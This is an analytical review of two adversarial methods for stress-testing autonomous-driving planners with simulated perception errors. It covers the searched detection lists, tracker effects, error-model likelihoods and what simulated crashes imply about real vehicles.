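The second phase tries to raise the score while keeping the crash. Each proposal picks a random part of the gap and puts the vehicle back on the list for that part, with a position error of up to 5 m in a random direction and random heading noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6°).

The search runs for 40 steps, with 100 proposals in each. Simulating all 4,000 would take a lot of computation, so the program first scores each proposal against the true scenes from the previous run. If any proposals beat the current score, it picks one of them at random and simulates the drive. It keeps the change only if the vehicle still crashes and the score is still higher. The search needs at most 40 simulated drives.

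Small offsets are useful to the search because they lower NDS very little. Suppose a drive has 400 vehicle-frames and the detector misses the car in 20 of them. Recall can then be no higher than 95%, which lowers NDS by about 0.03. If the detector instead reports the car in those 20 frames with an error of 0.4 m, every box still counts as a match, even at the strictest distance of 0.5 m. The average position error is 0.02 m, which lowers NDS by 0.002. The search can therefore recover most of the lost NDS by replacing misses with slightly misplaced boxes, provided that the vehicle still crashes.

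### A method borrowed from image classifiers

The second phase adapts the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) developed for image classifiers in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack uses only a classifier's answers to search for the smallest change to an image that makes the answer wrong. Earlier attacks usually needed the classifier's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, or at least its confidence scores.

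The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original image. A random search that starts from the original makes no progress, because almost every small change leaves the classifier's answer correct and doesn't show which direction to try next.

| | Image classifier | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An image of random noise | A gap long enough to cause a crash |
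| Aim of each step | Get closer to the original image | Raise the detection score |
| Keep the step if | The answer is still wrong | The vehicle still crashes |

Despite using so little information, the attack found changes about as small as those of the best gradient-based methods. It suits planners for the same reason. The tester can observe whether the vehicle crashed, but a planner that chooses between discrete options, such as overtaking or waiting, may have no useful gradient to follow. (Where the planner is a neural network, a gradient-based search becomes possible.)

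The version for planners is simpler than the original in that Sadeghi and colleagues keep the same proposal distribution throughout, while Brendel and colleagues adjust their step size so that about half of the sideways moves along the boundary still fool the classifier. Sadeghi and colleagues also have far fewer trials, since each one is a simulated drive. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), later versions of the Boundary Attack need significantly fewer trials because they estimate the direction of the gradient from the yes-or-no answers. Such a method might find higher-scoring crashes with the same 40 drives.

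### What the error model is for

Hanselmann and colleagues describe this earlier work as searching for adversarial samples from a perception error model. That description doesn't fit the work's main search, which draws errors from its own simple distribution and evaluates them by NDS or NDS-t. The error model, fitted to the detector BEVFusion, has three other uses.

Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues used the error model to adjust the settings of the driving system until 100 random samples caused no collision in any scenario. This excludes a system that crashes often under ordinary noise, but the true collision rate in a scenario could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, assuming the samples are independent. Even this limit is too optimistic if they used the same samples to adjust the settings and to run the final check.

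They also used the model after the search to judge how likely the errors were. The attacks had high likelihoods compared with BEVFusion's real errors, though small random changes to the attacks often prevented the crash.

The error model guides the choice of errors only in a variant of the search, where the likelihood under the model replaces the detection score (NDS). Corso and colleagues call this problem most-likely failure analysis. Which errors count as small depends heavily on the measure. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the first phase produced 48 missed detections. The search for a high NDS reduced them to 1, while the search for a high likelihood left 47. The error model apparently penalises misplaced boxes more than many of these misses, whereas NDS does the opposite.

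### Five scenarios in CARLA

The detector BEVFusion set a new record on nuScenes when it was introduced (*BEVFusion*, 2022). The error model is fitted to its detections on nuScenes, which also show what scores a good detector normally gets. BEVFusion itself never runs during the attack, which uses no sensor data.

The object list goes to a Kalman-filter tracker, which predicts where each vehicle will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction when a new box arrives. A box can update a track only if it lies within 2 m of the predicted position. The tracker starts a track after one detection and deletes it after one second without a detection.

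Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners. One follows a fixed path and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The other, from *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020), first solves a simplified version of the planning problem to choose a rough route, then refines this into a smooth path. In both stages, staying clear of the other vehicles' predicted paths is a hard constraint, which the planner may not violate to gain speed or comfort. This second planner found a plan in about 98% of 4,000 generated traffic situations, but it had perfect information about the positions of the other vehicles.

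The table gives the number of missed detections out of all vehicle-frames in each crash. The first phase is the same for both searches.

| Scenario | Planner | First phase | Search for high NDS | Search for high NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | IDM | 172 of 465 | 148 of 475 (NDS 0.81) | 63 of 473 (NDS-t 0.88) |
| Following a car that overtakes | IDM | 69 of 682 | 67 of 682 (0.94) | 35 of 709 (0.98) |
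| Overtaking a stationary car | Optimisation | 63 of 341 | 22 of 728 (0.96) | 2 of 341 (0.97) |
| Right turn | Optimisation | 70 of 817 | 27 of 627 (0.97) | 6 of 813 (0.98) |
| Left turn | Optimisation | 48 of 378 | 1 of 390 (0.98) | 1 of 384 (0.97) |

In the left turn, one missed detection and some misplaced boxes were enough to cause a crash, with an NDS of 0.98 in one search and 0.95 in the other. (The miss percentages in the paper's text are about ten times too small. For the right turn it gives 0.074%, but 6 misses out of 813 is 0.74%.) The errors were concentrated when the two vehicles were close, and the search barely altered the detections of cars not involved in the collision.

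Besides the missed frame, the left-turn attack included position errors, which averaged 0.06 m over the 389 detections. If the search displaced only the roughly 47 detections it had restored, their average error was about 0.5 m. The same calculation gives about 1 m for the NDS-t search.

The simplest scenario, following a car at constant speed, was the hardest to attack. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest this is because the planner only has to adapt its speed to the car ahead. The planner can also keep correcting its speed while it detects the car, whereas a vehicle that has begun to turn across traffic cannot easily undo the decision. Even after the NDS search, the attack still required the detector to miss the car in 31% of frames. The NDS-t search reduced this to 13%, but only by shifting the restored boxes by roughly 2 m on average, which is no longer a small error.

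The random phase also achieved little in the other car-following scenario, where the NDS search removed only 2 of the 69 misses. In the overtaking scenario, the crash with a high NDS came from a drive with more than twice as many vehicle-frames as before, so part of its higher score may come from a longer drive with more correct detections.

Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores on held-out nuScenes scenes, and most of those found by the NDS-t search scored higher than BEVFusion did in any scene of the validation set. The comparison somewhat favors the attacks, because they contain no false positives and leave every vehicle's size and velocity correct, while a real detector loses points on all three. MEGVII, the winner of the 2019 nuScenes challenge, lost 0.05 of its NDS through errors in size and velocity alone, averaged over ten object classes. The simulated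 scenes also contain only a few cars, while a nuScenes scene may contain dozens, many of them distant or partly hidden. The attacks are therefore probably less exceptional than their percentiles suggest, but they still show that a planner can crash even when its detections score highly.

### How small shifts mislead a tracker

A tracker handles a short gap in detections well, because it carries the vehicle forward at its last known speed, but it handles a series of small shifts less well, because it registers them as motion. Suppose an oncoming car is approaching at 10 m/s and the detector reports ten frames per second. In five successive frames, the boxes are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 m too far away. Each box is close enough to the predicted position to match the track, but the car appears to be approaching at only 7 m/s.

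If the car is really 40 m away in the last of these frames, it will arrive in 4 s. A planner that used the apparent position and speed would calculate 5.9 s and might turn across the car's path. A constant shift of 1.5 m would have changed the calculated arrival time by only 0.15 s. A Kalman filter adopts only part of a sudden change in speed, so the real effect would be smaller. Averaged over a drive of 384 frames, the five growing shifts amount to a position error of about 1 cm.

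*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used this weakness to attack a camera-based tracker with image patches designed to move a car's box slightly. With commonly recommended settings, hiding a car from the tracker requires the detector to miss it in 60 consecutive frames. But on 20 video clips, moving the box in a chosen direction for three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, while erasing it for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

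Jia and colleagues' attack also benefits from a delay in their tracker. Once the track has drifted away from the real car, the tracker starts another only after six new detections. Sadeghi and colleagues' tracker starts one immediately, although the old, misdirected track can survive for up to a second.

A second is long enough to matter if the planner decides only once a second, as it did in the tests of Eiras and colleagues. There, the planner assumed that other vehicles would follow their lane at constant speed, so an error in a vehicle's estimated speed would affect the whole eight-second plan. The planner's hard constraint would then keep its vehicle clear of the other car's predicted positions, which would be wrong.

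Sadeghi and colleagues noticed such successive shifts in their attacks but did not measure how many of the crashes depend on them.

### Replaying the other vehicles

To save time, Sadeghi and colleagues simulated the other vehicles only once, with perfect perception, and replayed their recorded motion in every later run. The vehicle under test still follows its own plans, so its object list changes as it moves, but the other vehicles don't brake or swerve to avoid it. In the terms used here, this is an open-loop test, although it covers a whole drive rather than a single frame. Replay also makes every run repeatable; otherwise, a proposal might pass or fail because of random variation in the simulator.

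They accept the shortcut because their scenarios involve little interaction, and they report very little difference from a full closed-loop simulation but give no figures. This comparison may not show much, because in at least three of the five scenarios the moving traffic travels at constant velocity by design, so it would not have reacted to the vehicle in the full simulation either.

Replaying recorded traffic can distort results badly when a planner leaves the recorded path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that such a simulation quickly diverges from what would really happen, and its nuPlan benchmark offers reactive vehicles as an alternative. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the automated vehicle departed from the recording, replayed traffic led to many collisions, and learned models of how other drivers react led to far fewer.

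The size of the effect depends on the kind of crash. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four planners through 656 pairs of simulated drives, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes for obstacles. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with braking traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed car drove into a vehicle that was no longer where it had been in the recording. Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139, which is not a significant change.

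Sadeghi and colleagues mostly try to cause crashes in which the planner's vehicle turns into another car's path or runs into the car ahead. A car in front would seldom react to a vehicle approaching from behind, so replay should make little difference in the two car-following scenarios. In the left-turn and overtaking scenarios, an oncoming driver might brake in time. That would turn some of the crashes into near misses, though the planner would still have made a dangerous mistake.

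## How does a search inside the error model find plausible failures?

Sadeghi and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, so they have to guess at changes to the object list and test them. If the planner is a neural network, its gradients show which change would move the planned path in a given direction. Hanselmann and colleagues use these gradients to attack a learned planner through their error model, EMPERROR. They alter the latent vectors from which EMPERROR generates the boxes (32 numbers for each possible box) rather than the boxes themselves, so the search can only reach lists that the error model can produce.

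An earlier search changed the traffic instead of the perception. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searched the latent space of a model of traffic motion for manoeuvres by other cars that make a planner crash. Some crashes were unavoidable, so a second search looked for a safe way out, and found one in 87% of their rule-based planner's crashes. EMPERROR's attack doesn't need this check because the other road users move as they did in the nuScenes recording. The human driver had no collision there, so a safe path always exists.

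### The planner

The planner is a transformer trained to reproduce the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The collision test checks the planned path twice a second. At 50 km/h the vehicle moves 7 m between checks, more than the length of a car, so the test could miss a collision with a pedestrian.

Even without an attack, this planner is far from ready for the road. With real detections, its path ends about 2.6 m from the human driver's after three seconds and leads to a collision in 3.2–3.4% of scenes (single annotated frames).

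### What the search maximises

Let Z be all the latent vectors for a scene. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

C(Z) = −min d(τ_t, s_n,t) + λ Σₙ log p(zₙ | S, M)

such that |zₙₖ − μₙₖ| ≤ κ σₙₖ for every latent number

In the first term, τ_t is the vehicle's planned position at time t, s_n,t is the true position of object n at that time, and d is the distance between their centres. The minimum is over all objects and times, so C rises as the path comes closer to the nearest road user. The second term is the log-likelihood of the latent vectors under EMPERROR's prior encoder, and its weight λ is 0.1. The last line keeps each number in the latent vectors within κ standard deviations σ of its mean μ, where the prior encoder gives both σ and μ.

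The chain rule gives the effect of a latent vector on the distance:

∂d/∂z = ∂d/∂τ · ∂τ/∂B̃ · ∂B̃/∂z

From right to left, the factors describe how the boxes B̃ change with the latent vector, how the plan changes with the boxes, and how the distance changes with the plan. The tester needs access to the inside of the planner to compute the middle factor. One step in the chain isn't smooth, because EMPERROR drops any box whose score is below 0.2. The gradient doesn't capture the effect of a box disappearing, so this search may be worse at finding dangerous missed detections than dangerous shifts in the boxes.

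For example, suppose the vehicle is standing in a queue, with its centre 7 m behind the centre of the car in front. Given the typical list, the planner keeps the vehicle still. The search gradually changes the latent vectors until the list places the car in front 2 m too far ahead and gives it a speed of 2 m/s. The planner then moves the vehicle forward by 2.6 m. The real car in front hasn't moved, so the distance between the centres falls to 4.4 m, and the cars collide if both are 4.5 m long.

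### The search procedure

The search goes through these steps for each scene:

1. Run the prior encoder once, and set every latent vector to its mean.
2. Generate the boxes, run the planner, and take one gradient step that increases C.
3. Move any latent number that is now outside its limits back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Check whether the vehicle's box overlaps any true object's box along the new plan. If it does, the search has succeeded. Otherwise, repeat from step 2, for up to 100 steps.
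5. Start again without the object that the last trial aimed at, for up to five trials.

The extra trials produce several dangerous lists for the same scene. They also help when the nearest object is a poor target. For example, a car parked beside the vehicle may be closest throughout the plan, although no plausible error would make the planner steer into it. Without the extra trials, the search would ignore a pedestrian further ahead, because the first term depends only on the nearest object. Rempe and colleagues dealt with the same problem by giving every car some weight and the closest car the most.

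### What a limit of κ standard deviations allows

Hanselmann and colleagues tried κ = 1, 2 and 3. For a single latent number, a limit of three standard deviations excludes only 0.27% of random draws. But each query has 32 latent numbers, and a scene with 20 objects has 4,736 in all.

| κ | Random draws for one query that lie within the limit | Log-density at a corner of the permitted region, compared with a typical draw | Numbers beyond the limit in a random draw for the whole scene |
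|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in a million | Equal | About 1,500 |
| 2 | 23% | 48 lower | About 215 |
| 3 | 92% | 128 lower | About 13 |

The second column is the probability for one number raised to the power of 32. For κ = 1, this is 0.683³² ≈ 0.000005.

The third column uses natural logarithms. If u is a number's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the log-density of a latent vector is −½ Σu² plus a constant. Σu² is about 32 in a typical draw and 32κ² at a corner, where all 32 numbers are at their limits. With κ = 3, the log-densities differ by ½ × (288 − 32) = 128, so the corner is about 4 × 10⁵⁵ times less likely than a typical draw. The limit alone would permit error patterns that random sampling would never produce.

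A limit of one standard deviation on each number excludes nearly every random draw, but it still lets the search move all the numbers in a harmful direction together, which random draws hardly ever do. Suppose each of the 32 numbers shifts the planned path by 0.25 m per standard deviation. In a random draw, the positive and negative shifts mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. If the search moves every number by 0.625 standard deviations in the harmful direction, the path shifts by 5 m. A random draw would shift it that far in that direction only about once in 5,000 times, even though the search's vector has a higher density than a typical draw.

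This is possible because a high-density region can have low probability in high dimensions. *StressDream* (2026), which steers generative video models to stress-test policies, explains that a Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but random draws almost never fall near it. They concentrate in a thin shell about √D from the mean, where D is the number of dimensions and distance is measured in standard deviations. For one of EMPERROR's latent vectors, that distance is √32 ≈ 5.7.

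*Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that a vector at the right distance can still be implausible. A vector in which every number is one standard deviation above its mean lies at a distance of √32, but no random draw looks like that. That vector is also a corner of the region that κ = 1 permits.

The limit also depends on the error model. If the prior encoder's standard deviations are twice as large as they should be, κ = 3 allows deviations of up to six true standard deviations. Replacing the KL divergence in EMPERROR's training reduces this risk.

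### How the likelihood term keeps the search near the mean

The likelihood term makes the corners costly. Apart from a constant, it equals

−(λ/2) Σu² = −0.05 Σu²

and the search trades it directly against the distance in metres. Moving one number by three standard deviations costs as much as 0.45 m of distance. Moving all 32 numbers of one query to a corner costs 14.4 m, so it raises C only if it brings the path more than 14.4 m closer to another road user.

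In the queue example, the path came 2.6 m closer. This gain can offset a Σu² of at most 52 across the whole scene, whereas a random draw for a scene with 20 objects has a Σu² of about 4,700. The latent vectors that maximise the objective are therefore much closer to the mean than random ones.

The term also determines which numbers move. If a number reduces the distance by g metres per standard deviation, and the effect is linear, C is highest where

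u = g / λ = 10g

A number with g = 0.05 moves by half a standard deviation, and one with g = 0.3 or more reaches the limit at κ = 3. Numbers with no effect on the path stay at their means, which helps keep irrelevant objects unchanged.

The search doesn't always reach this maximum. Its optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size for each number separately and at first changes all of them by about 0.1 per step, even those that barely affect the path. A collision found early in the search may therefore involve some unnecessary changes.

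A penalty like this has a known side effect. *D-Flow* (2024), which describes a similar search in image generators, notes that it pulls the latent vector towards the mean and away from where most of the probability lies. The method proposed there instead rewards a typical distance r from the mean:

log p(r) = (d − 1) log r − r²/2 + constant

With d = 32 dimensions, the probability density of a random draw's distance r from the mean is highest at r = √31 ≈ 5.6. For a planner test, a search biased towards the mean may be acceptable, because the mean gives a typical object list. However, this bias favours failures that need only a slight change to that list, and error patterns that are just as common in random draws but far from the mean would be harder to find.

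### How much the collision rate rises

The table shows the percentage of scenes with a collision. The second column uses EMPERROR's typical list, with all latent vectors set to their means. The percentages in brackets are relative increases over the rates in that column.

| Target detector | No attack | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% (+20%) | 5.09% (+43%) | 5.88% (+65%) |
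| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% (+33%) | 5.27% (+57%) | 6.20% (+85%) |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% (+33%) | 5.35% (+49%) | 6.28% (+75%) |

The largest increase in collision rate is for BEVFormer, from 3.36% to 6.20%. Hanselmann and colleagues report this relative increase as "up to 85%". The absolute increase is 2.8 percentage points, or 28 more collisions per 1,000 scenes. In 938 of every 1,000 scenes, the search found no collision in up to 500 steps.

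The rate rises with κ and shows no sign of levelling off at 3, so the size of the increase depends partly on where the limit was set. The rise also shows that the likelihood term wasn't the only constraint on the search. If it had kept every number within one standard deviation, a higher κ would have made no difference.

The scenes aren't independent, because consecutive frames are only half a second apart. A vehicle waiting in a queue for ten seconds provides 20 nearly identical scenes, and the same weakness could cause a collision in each. A count of separate situations would show how widespread the problem is.

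The planner may withstand perception errors in the remaining scenes only because it makes little use of the objects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners tested on nuScenes tend to rely mostly on the vehicle's own speed and similar information if they receive it, and make too little use of perception. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), setting the speed input of one such planner, VAD, to zero raised its path error by more than 800%. Both studies concern networks that plan from camera images, so their results may not apply to Hanselmann and colleagues' planner, though it also receives the vehicle's speed. Giving that planner an empty object list and measuring how much its plan changes would show how much it relies on the objects.

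### Would random draws have done as well?

The unattacked rate comes from one list per scene, while the attack tries up to 500 and presumably succeeds if any of them causes a collision. Drawing 500 random lists from EMPERROR would also find more collisions than drawing one. For instance, if one random list in 1,000 leads to a collision in a scene, 500 draws have a 39% chance of including at least one such list.

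Hanselmann and colleagues don't report a test with random draws in the paper or on the project's website. The results show that EMPERROR can produce lists that cause these additional collisions, but not how many of the collisions required a gradient search.

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same lead author, included this comparison for a different kind of attack. It changed the steering and acceleration of other cars in CARLA to cause collisions with an imitation-learned planner that had perfect perception. Each method ran 240 searches, covering 80 routes with one, two and four other cars, and had 180 seconds on a graphics card for each search.

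| Method | Searches that found a collision | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (KING) | 82.5% | 1.90 s |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 68.3% | 1.40 s |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 s |

Random search found collisions about four fifths as often as the gradient search. With only one other car, it was slightly faster at finding collisions in half of the routes (9.3 s against 10.0 s), so the gradients mainly helped in the harder cases. These proportions may not hold for perception errors, because driving a car into someone's path is a more powerful attack than misreporting where it is, and random draws might do relatively worse when dangerous errors are rare. Still, the results are a good reason to run the missing comparison of the two methods on perception errors. Both should get the same computing time, which would allow more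 random draws than gradient steps because a random draw doesn't require calculating a gradient.

### Sudden braking and acceleration

The attack mostly affects the planner's speed rather than its steering. In one published example, the vehicle accelerates for no reason and gets too close to the traffic in front. In another, it brakes suddenly and dangerously. Some of the unwarranted acceleration happens in stationary traffic.

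Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the planner is told to drive straight ahead in most scenes. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, about 75% of the driving in nuScenes is straight. A planner trained on such data gets many examples of stopping and starting but few of swerving, so its speed is probably easier to influence than its direction.

Another possible explanation is that camera-based detectors misjudge depth more than direction. When one vehicle follows another, a depth error changes the apparent gap between them, which can make the planner brake or accelerate. Separate results for turns and straight driving would help decide between the two explanations, since under the first, steering errors should be more common where the planner has a command to turn.

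Collisions caused by braking call for caution, because the road users behind the vehicle don't react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m apart. The front car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after 10 m. In the recording, the car behind continues at 10 m/s and hits it after 2.5 s. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would need 20 m to stop and have 25 m available, so the result would be a needless emergency stop but not a collision. The published rates combine braking and acceleration, so it isn't clear how many of the additional collisions are of this type.

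### Compared with a black-box search

| | Black-box search (Sadeghi and colleagues) | Latent search (Hanselmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the planner | Run it and observe the result | Gradients |
| Role of the error model | Optional | Essential, and must be differentiable |
| What limits the errors | Detection score over the whole drive | Likelihood and κ, within one frame |
| Errors available | Misses and errors of position and heading | All errors EMPERROR can produce, including false positives and wrong velocities |
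| What counts as failure | Any rule that a drive passes or fails | A collision, reached through a smooth distance |
| Length of the test | A whole drive, with a tracker | One three-second plan, without a tracker |

The two kinds of limit permit different attacks. A detection score is an average, so a large error in one frame barely changes it if the rest of a long drive is nearly perfect. Such an error can't be averaged out in the latent search, because κ applies to every query separately. But κ doesn't directly limit the error in metres. If, in EMPERROR's model of a detector, distant cars are often misplaced by 5 m, a small latent change can move such a car that far, while a nearby car may hardly move. This is an advantage over a fixed bound on the offset, provided that the error model represents the detector accurately.

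The search needs gradients, which rules out many planners used in practice. Estimating the gradient by changing each latent number slightly and rerunning the planner would take 4,736 extra runs per step for a scene with 20 objects. When Rempe and colleagues estimated gradients for a simpler attack on traffic, the attack ran about 40 times slower and took several hours per scenario.

They avoided this problem by training a differentiable traffic model to stand in for the planner. The model predicts the paths of the planner's vehicle and the other cars, and the search keeps correcting the predicted path of the planner's vehicle to match what the real planner does. For a rule-based planner, that path was off by 1.23 m on average at the end of the search. The attack still raised the collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4%, in scenarios chosen beforehand as likely to produce a useful collision. A stand-in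 for EMPERROR's attack would have to predict how the planner responds to faulty object lists, which a model of ordinary traffic doesn't learn.

KING could leave the planner out of its gradient because another car can get closer to the vehicle by driving towards it, whatever the vehicle does. Ignoring the planner's response even improved the results within the time limit (82.5% against 75.8%). A search over perception errors can't leave the planner out, because a wrong box affects the vehicle only through the planner.

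The same limit can be used with different types of search. A tester could keep EMPERROR's latent space, likelihood term and κ, but explore the space with random draws or an evolutionary algorithm, without the planner's gradients. This would extend the method to rule-based planners and, on a learned planner, provide the missing comparison with random search.

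## What does a failure found this way say about the real vehicle?

A simulated crash shows that the planner fails when it receives a certain object list. Before concluding that the real vehicle is dangerous, an engineer also needs to know that the detector produces such lists often enough to matter. Suppose a planner hits a parked van whenever the van disappears from the list for two seconds. The failure is urgent if the detector loses a nearby van once a week, but not if it never loses one within 50 m.

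| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The planner crashes in simulation with a given list | The planner fails on this list | Whether the detector would return it |
| The errors have a high likelihood or an ordinary size | Weakly, that the detector could return the list | Whether the detector ever makes these errors together |
| The same errors appear in the detector's logs | The detector can make them | How often they occur in a dangerous situation |
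| Random draws from an error model lead to crashes at a certain rate | How often the failure would occur | Whether the model is right about rare errors |

### What a high likelihood means

Sadeghi and colleagues tested how plausible their attacks were by computing the likelihood of the errors under their model of BEVFusion. Compared with the likelihoods of BEVFusion's real errors on held-out nuScenes scenes, the attacks ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles. When the researchers searched directly for attacks with a high likelihood, the attacks reached the 99th percentile in every scenario except the right turn.

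Ranks this high are a little suspicious, because a list at the 99th percentile of the detector's real lists isn't typical. The attacks probably rank this high because most of their boxes are too accurate, and an error model's density is usually highest for boxes with almost no error. After the first phase of the search, every box still on the list is exactly where the vehicle is, and the attacks found by searching for likelihood have average position errors of 1 cm or less.

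As with EMPERROR's latent vectors, a high density at one point does not mean a high probability. Suppose a detector's position error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each of two directions. The density is highest at zero error, but the chance that a box lies within 1 cm of the true position is only about 1 in 1,800. The chance that ten boxes all lie that close is less than 1 in 10³². The detector will therefore almost never return the list with the highest density.

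*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers one remedy, which is to check whether a sample's log-density is close to the average rather than whether it is high. This test might flag many of the attacks as unusual. But it reduces each list to one number, so a list with one dangerous error and many boxes that are slightly too accurate could still pass.

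Likelihood rankings also depend on the choice of variables, an objection that *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes to Le Lan and Dinh. For example, an error model can express a distance error in metres or as a share of the true distance. Changing from metres to shares multiplies the density by the distance, so it raises the log-density by 1.6 more for a car at 50 m than for one at 10 m. The log-likelihoods of the attacks range only from about −1.3 to 2.7. If these are averages per vehicle, as their size suggests, switching to shares could change how the attacks rank against real scenes with cars at other distances.

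Sadeghi and colleagues point out that calculating the probability of a crash would require adding up the density over every list that causes one, which nobody can do in practice. They conclude that they cannot show whether such errors are frequent enough to breach a safety threshold.

### Small changes and random samples

Sadeghi and colleagues also altered each attack by randomly switching some detections on or off and adding position noise, with ten variations at each strength. The share of attacks that still caused a crash fell quickly as the changes grew, while the detection scores stayed high for longer. They describe the attacks as relatively isolated, meaning that most lists of detections close to a dangerous one are harmless.

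An isolated attack probably has a low chance of occurring, because few lists would produce the same crash. But there may be many such attacks, and a million of them, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, would together cause a crash in one drive out of 1,000. The search returns only a handful of attacks per scenario, so it doesn't show how many exist.

The test may also make attacks look more isolated than they are, because it changes each frame independently. Suppose a crash requires 20 misses in a row, and the test restores each missed detection with a probability of 5%. All 20 misses remain in only 36% of the variations. In the others, one restored box may be enough to warn the planner, because the tracker starts a track after one detection. The attack would look fragile even if the detector often lost vehicles for 20 frames at a time. For errors that persist, lengthening, shortening or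 moving the whole gap would be a fairer test.

Before the search began, 100 random draws per scenario caused no crash. The crash rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate 100 draws would produce no crash about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The result is therefore compatible with the attacks, but it doesn't show whether their probability is one in 100 or one in a trillion.

### Why ordinary error sizes are weak evidence

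Hanselmann and colleagues compared the errors in EMPERROR's successful attacks at the widest limit, κ = 3, with DETR3D's errors on the same recordings. The median and spread of the attacks' errors were similar to DETR3D's or smaller, which they take as a sign that the attacks are realistic and conservative.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the attacks generally work by making huge errors. But the comparison combines the errors of many objects, and an attack may depend on the error in just one. If a list has 20 boxes and the search seriously misplaces only the car ahead, 95% of the boxes are unaffected, and the median and quartiles hardly change. The errors may also be small partly because the search starts from the mean of each latent distribution. If a detector reports a car 2 m too near half the time and 2 m too far otherwise, a list based on the mean may put the car almost exactly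 where it is.

The size of an error also doesn't show its direction. A search can pick the harmful direction every time, even though the detector may rarely err that way for a car directly ahead.

The error sizes also don't show which errors occur together. Suppose an attack works only if the car ahead appears both 2 m too far away and 2 m/s too fast, and the detector makes each of these errors in 5% of frames. It might make both at once in 5% of frames or in none. Separate boxplots of position and velocity errors would look the same in either case.

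### When the search finds the error model's mistakes

An error model only approximates the detector, and a search for crashes may favour lists for which the approximation is bad. Suppose 1% of the lists a model produces are ones the detector would never return, and half of those cause a crash because the planner has never been trained on anything like them. If 0.1% of the realistic lists cause a crash, random draws would yield about five crashes from impossible lists for each crash from a realistic one. A search could raise that ratio, since it moves towards whatever causes crashes most easily.

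A good average likelihood on real detections would not rule this out. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from noise. Its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 lower than the excellent model's, a negligible difference for data with many dimensions.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in a related problem, planning with a learned world model. The model predicts what a robot will observe after a series of actions, and the planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. In one task, a simulated agent had to pass through a door to the next room. The plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, but in only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted result kept improving, so the longer search was increasingly finding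 errors in the world model.

Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range in the training data, but this only partly helped. The share of solved problems that the search later lost fell from 52% to 37%. In a robot-arm task, it stayed at 16%, because the search combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. EMPERROR's limit κ similarly restricts each latent number separately. Scores based on the world model's own predictions were also little better than guessing at telling good plans from bad. An error model's own likelihood may be just as poor a guide, although EMPERROR's likelihood term keeps its search closer to familiar values than a plain limit would.

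Running a search on a system whose behaviour is known shows how often it finds failures that could not really happen. *StressDream* does this with a toy car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of steps. The search, which includes a term to keep its random inputs typical, pushed the learned model towards failures only when the real dynamics allowed them. A similar test for EMPERROR would use an artificial detector with known error rules. Engineers would fit EMPERROR to the detector's output, run the attack, and count how many of the resulting detection lists the detector could have produced.

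Sadeghi and colleagues reply that the same criticism applies to anyone who estimates a crash rate by drawing random samples from an error model. Since no error model can be fully trusted, they see an advantage in finding failures separately from estimating their probability. A failure can reveal a weakness in the planner that an engineer can understand and fix. They compare their method to fuzzing, which tests software by giving it unusual inputs to see what breaks it.

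The reply is convincing for finding faults but less so for deciding which ones to fix, because changes to a planner have side effects. For instance, engineers could make a tracker update its speed estimates more slowly, so that a few shifted boxes no longer mislead it, but the vehicle would also respond later to a car that really brakes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. The reply also fits Sadeghi and colleagues' own main search better than EMPERROR's. Their search doesn't need an error model to propose errors, whereas the main reason to prefer EMPERROR's lists to arbitrary ones is that they resemble the detector's.

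### Looking for the failure in real data

The most direct check is to look for the same pattern in detector output that wasn't used to fit the error model. Kaul and colleagues already provide some evidence for simple gaps in detection. They found that BEVFusion, the detector behind Sadeghi and colleagues' error model, once missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 16 seconds. This detector therefore does make errors like the long gaps from the first phase of the attacks, though not necessarily for an oncoming car during a left turn.

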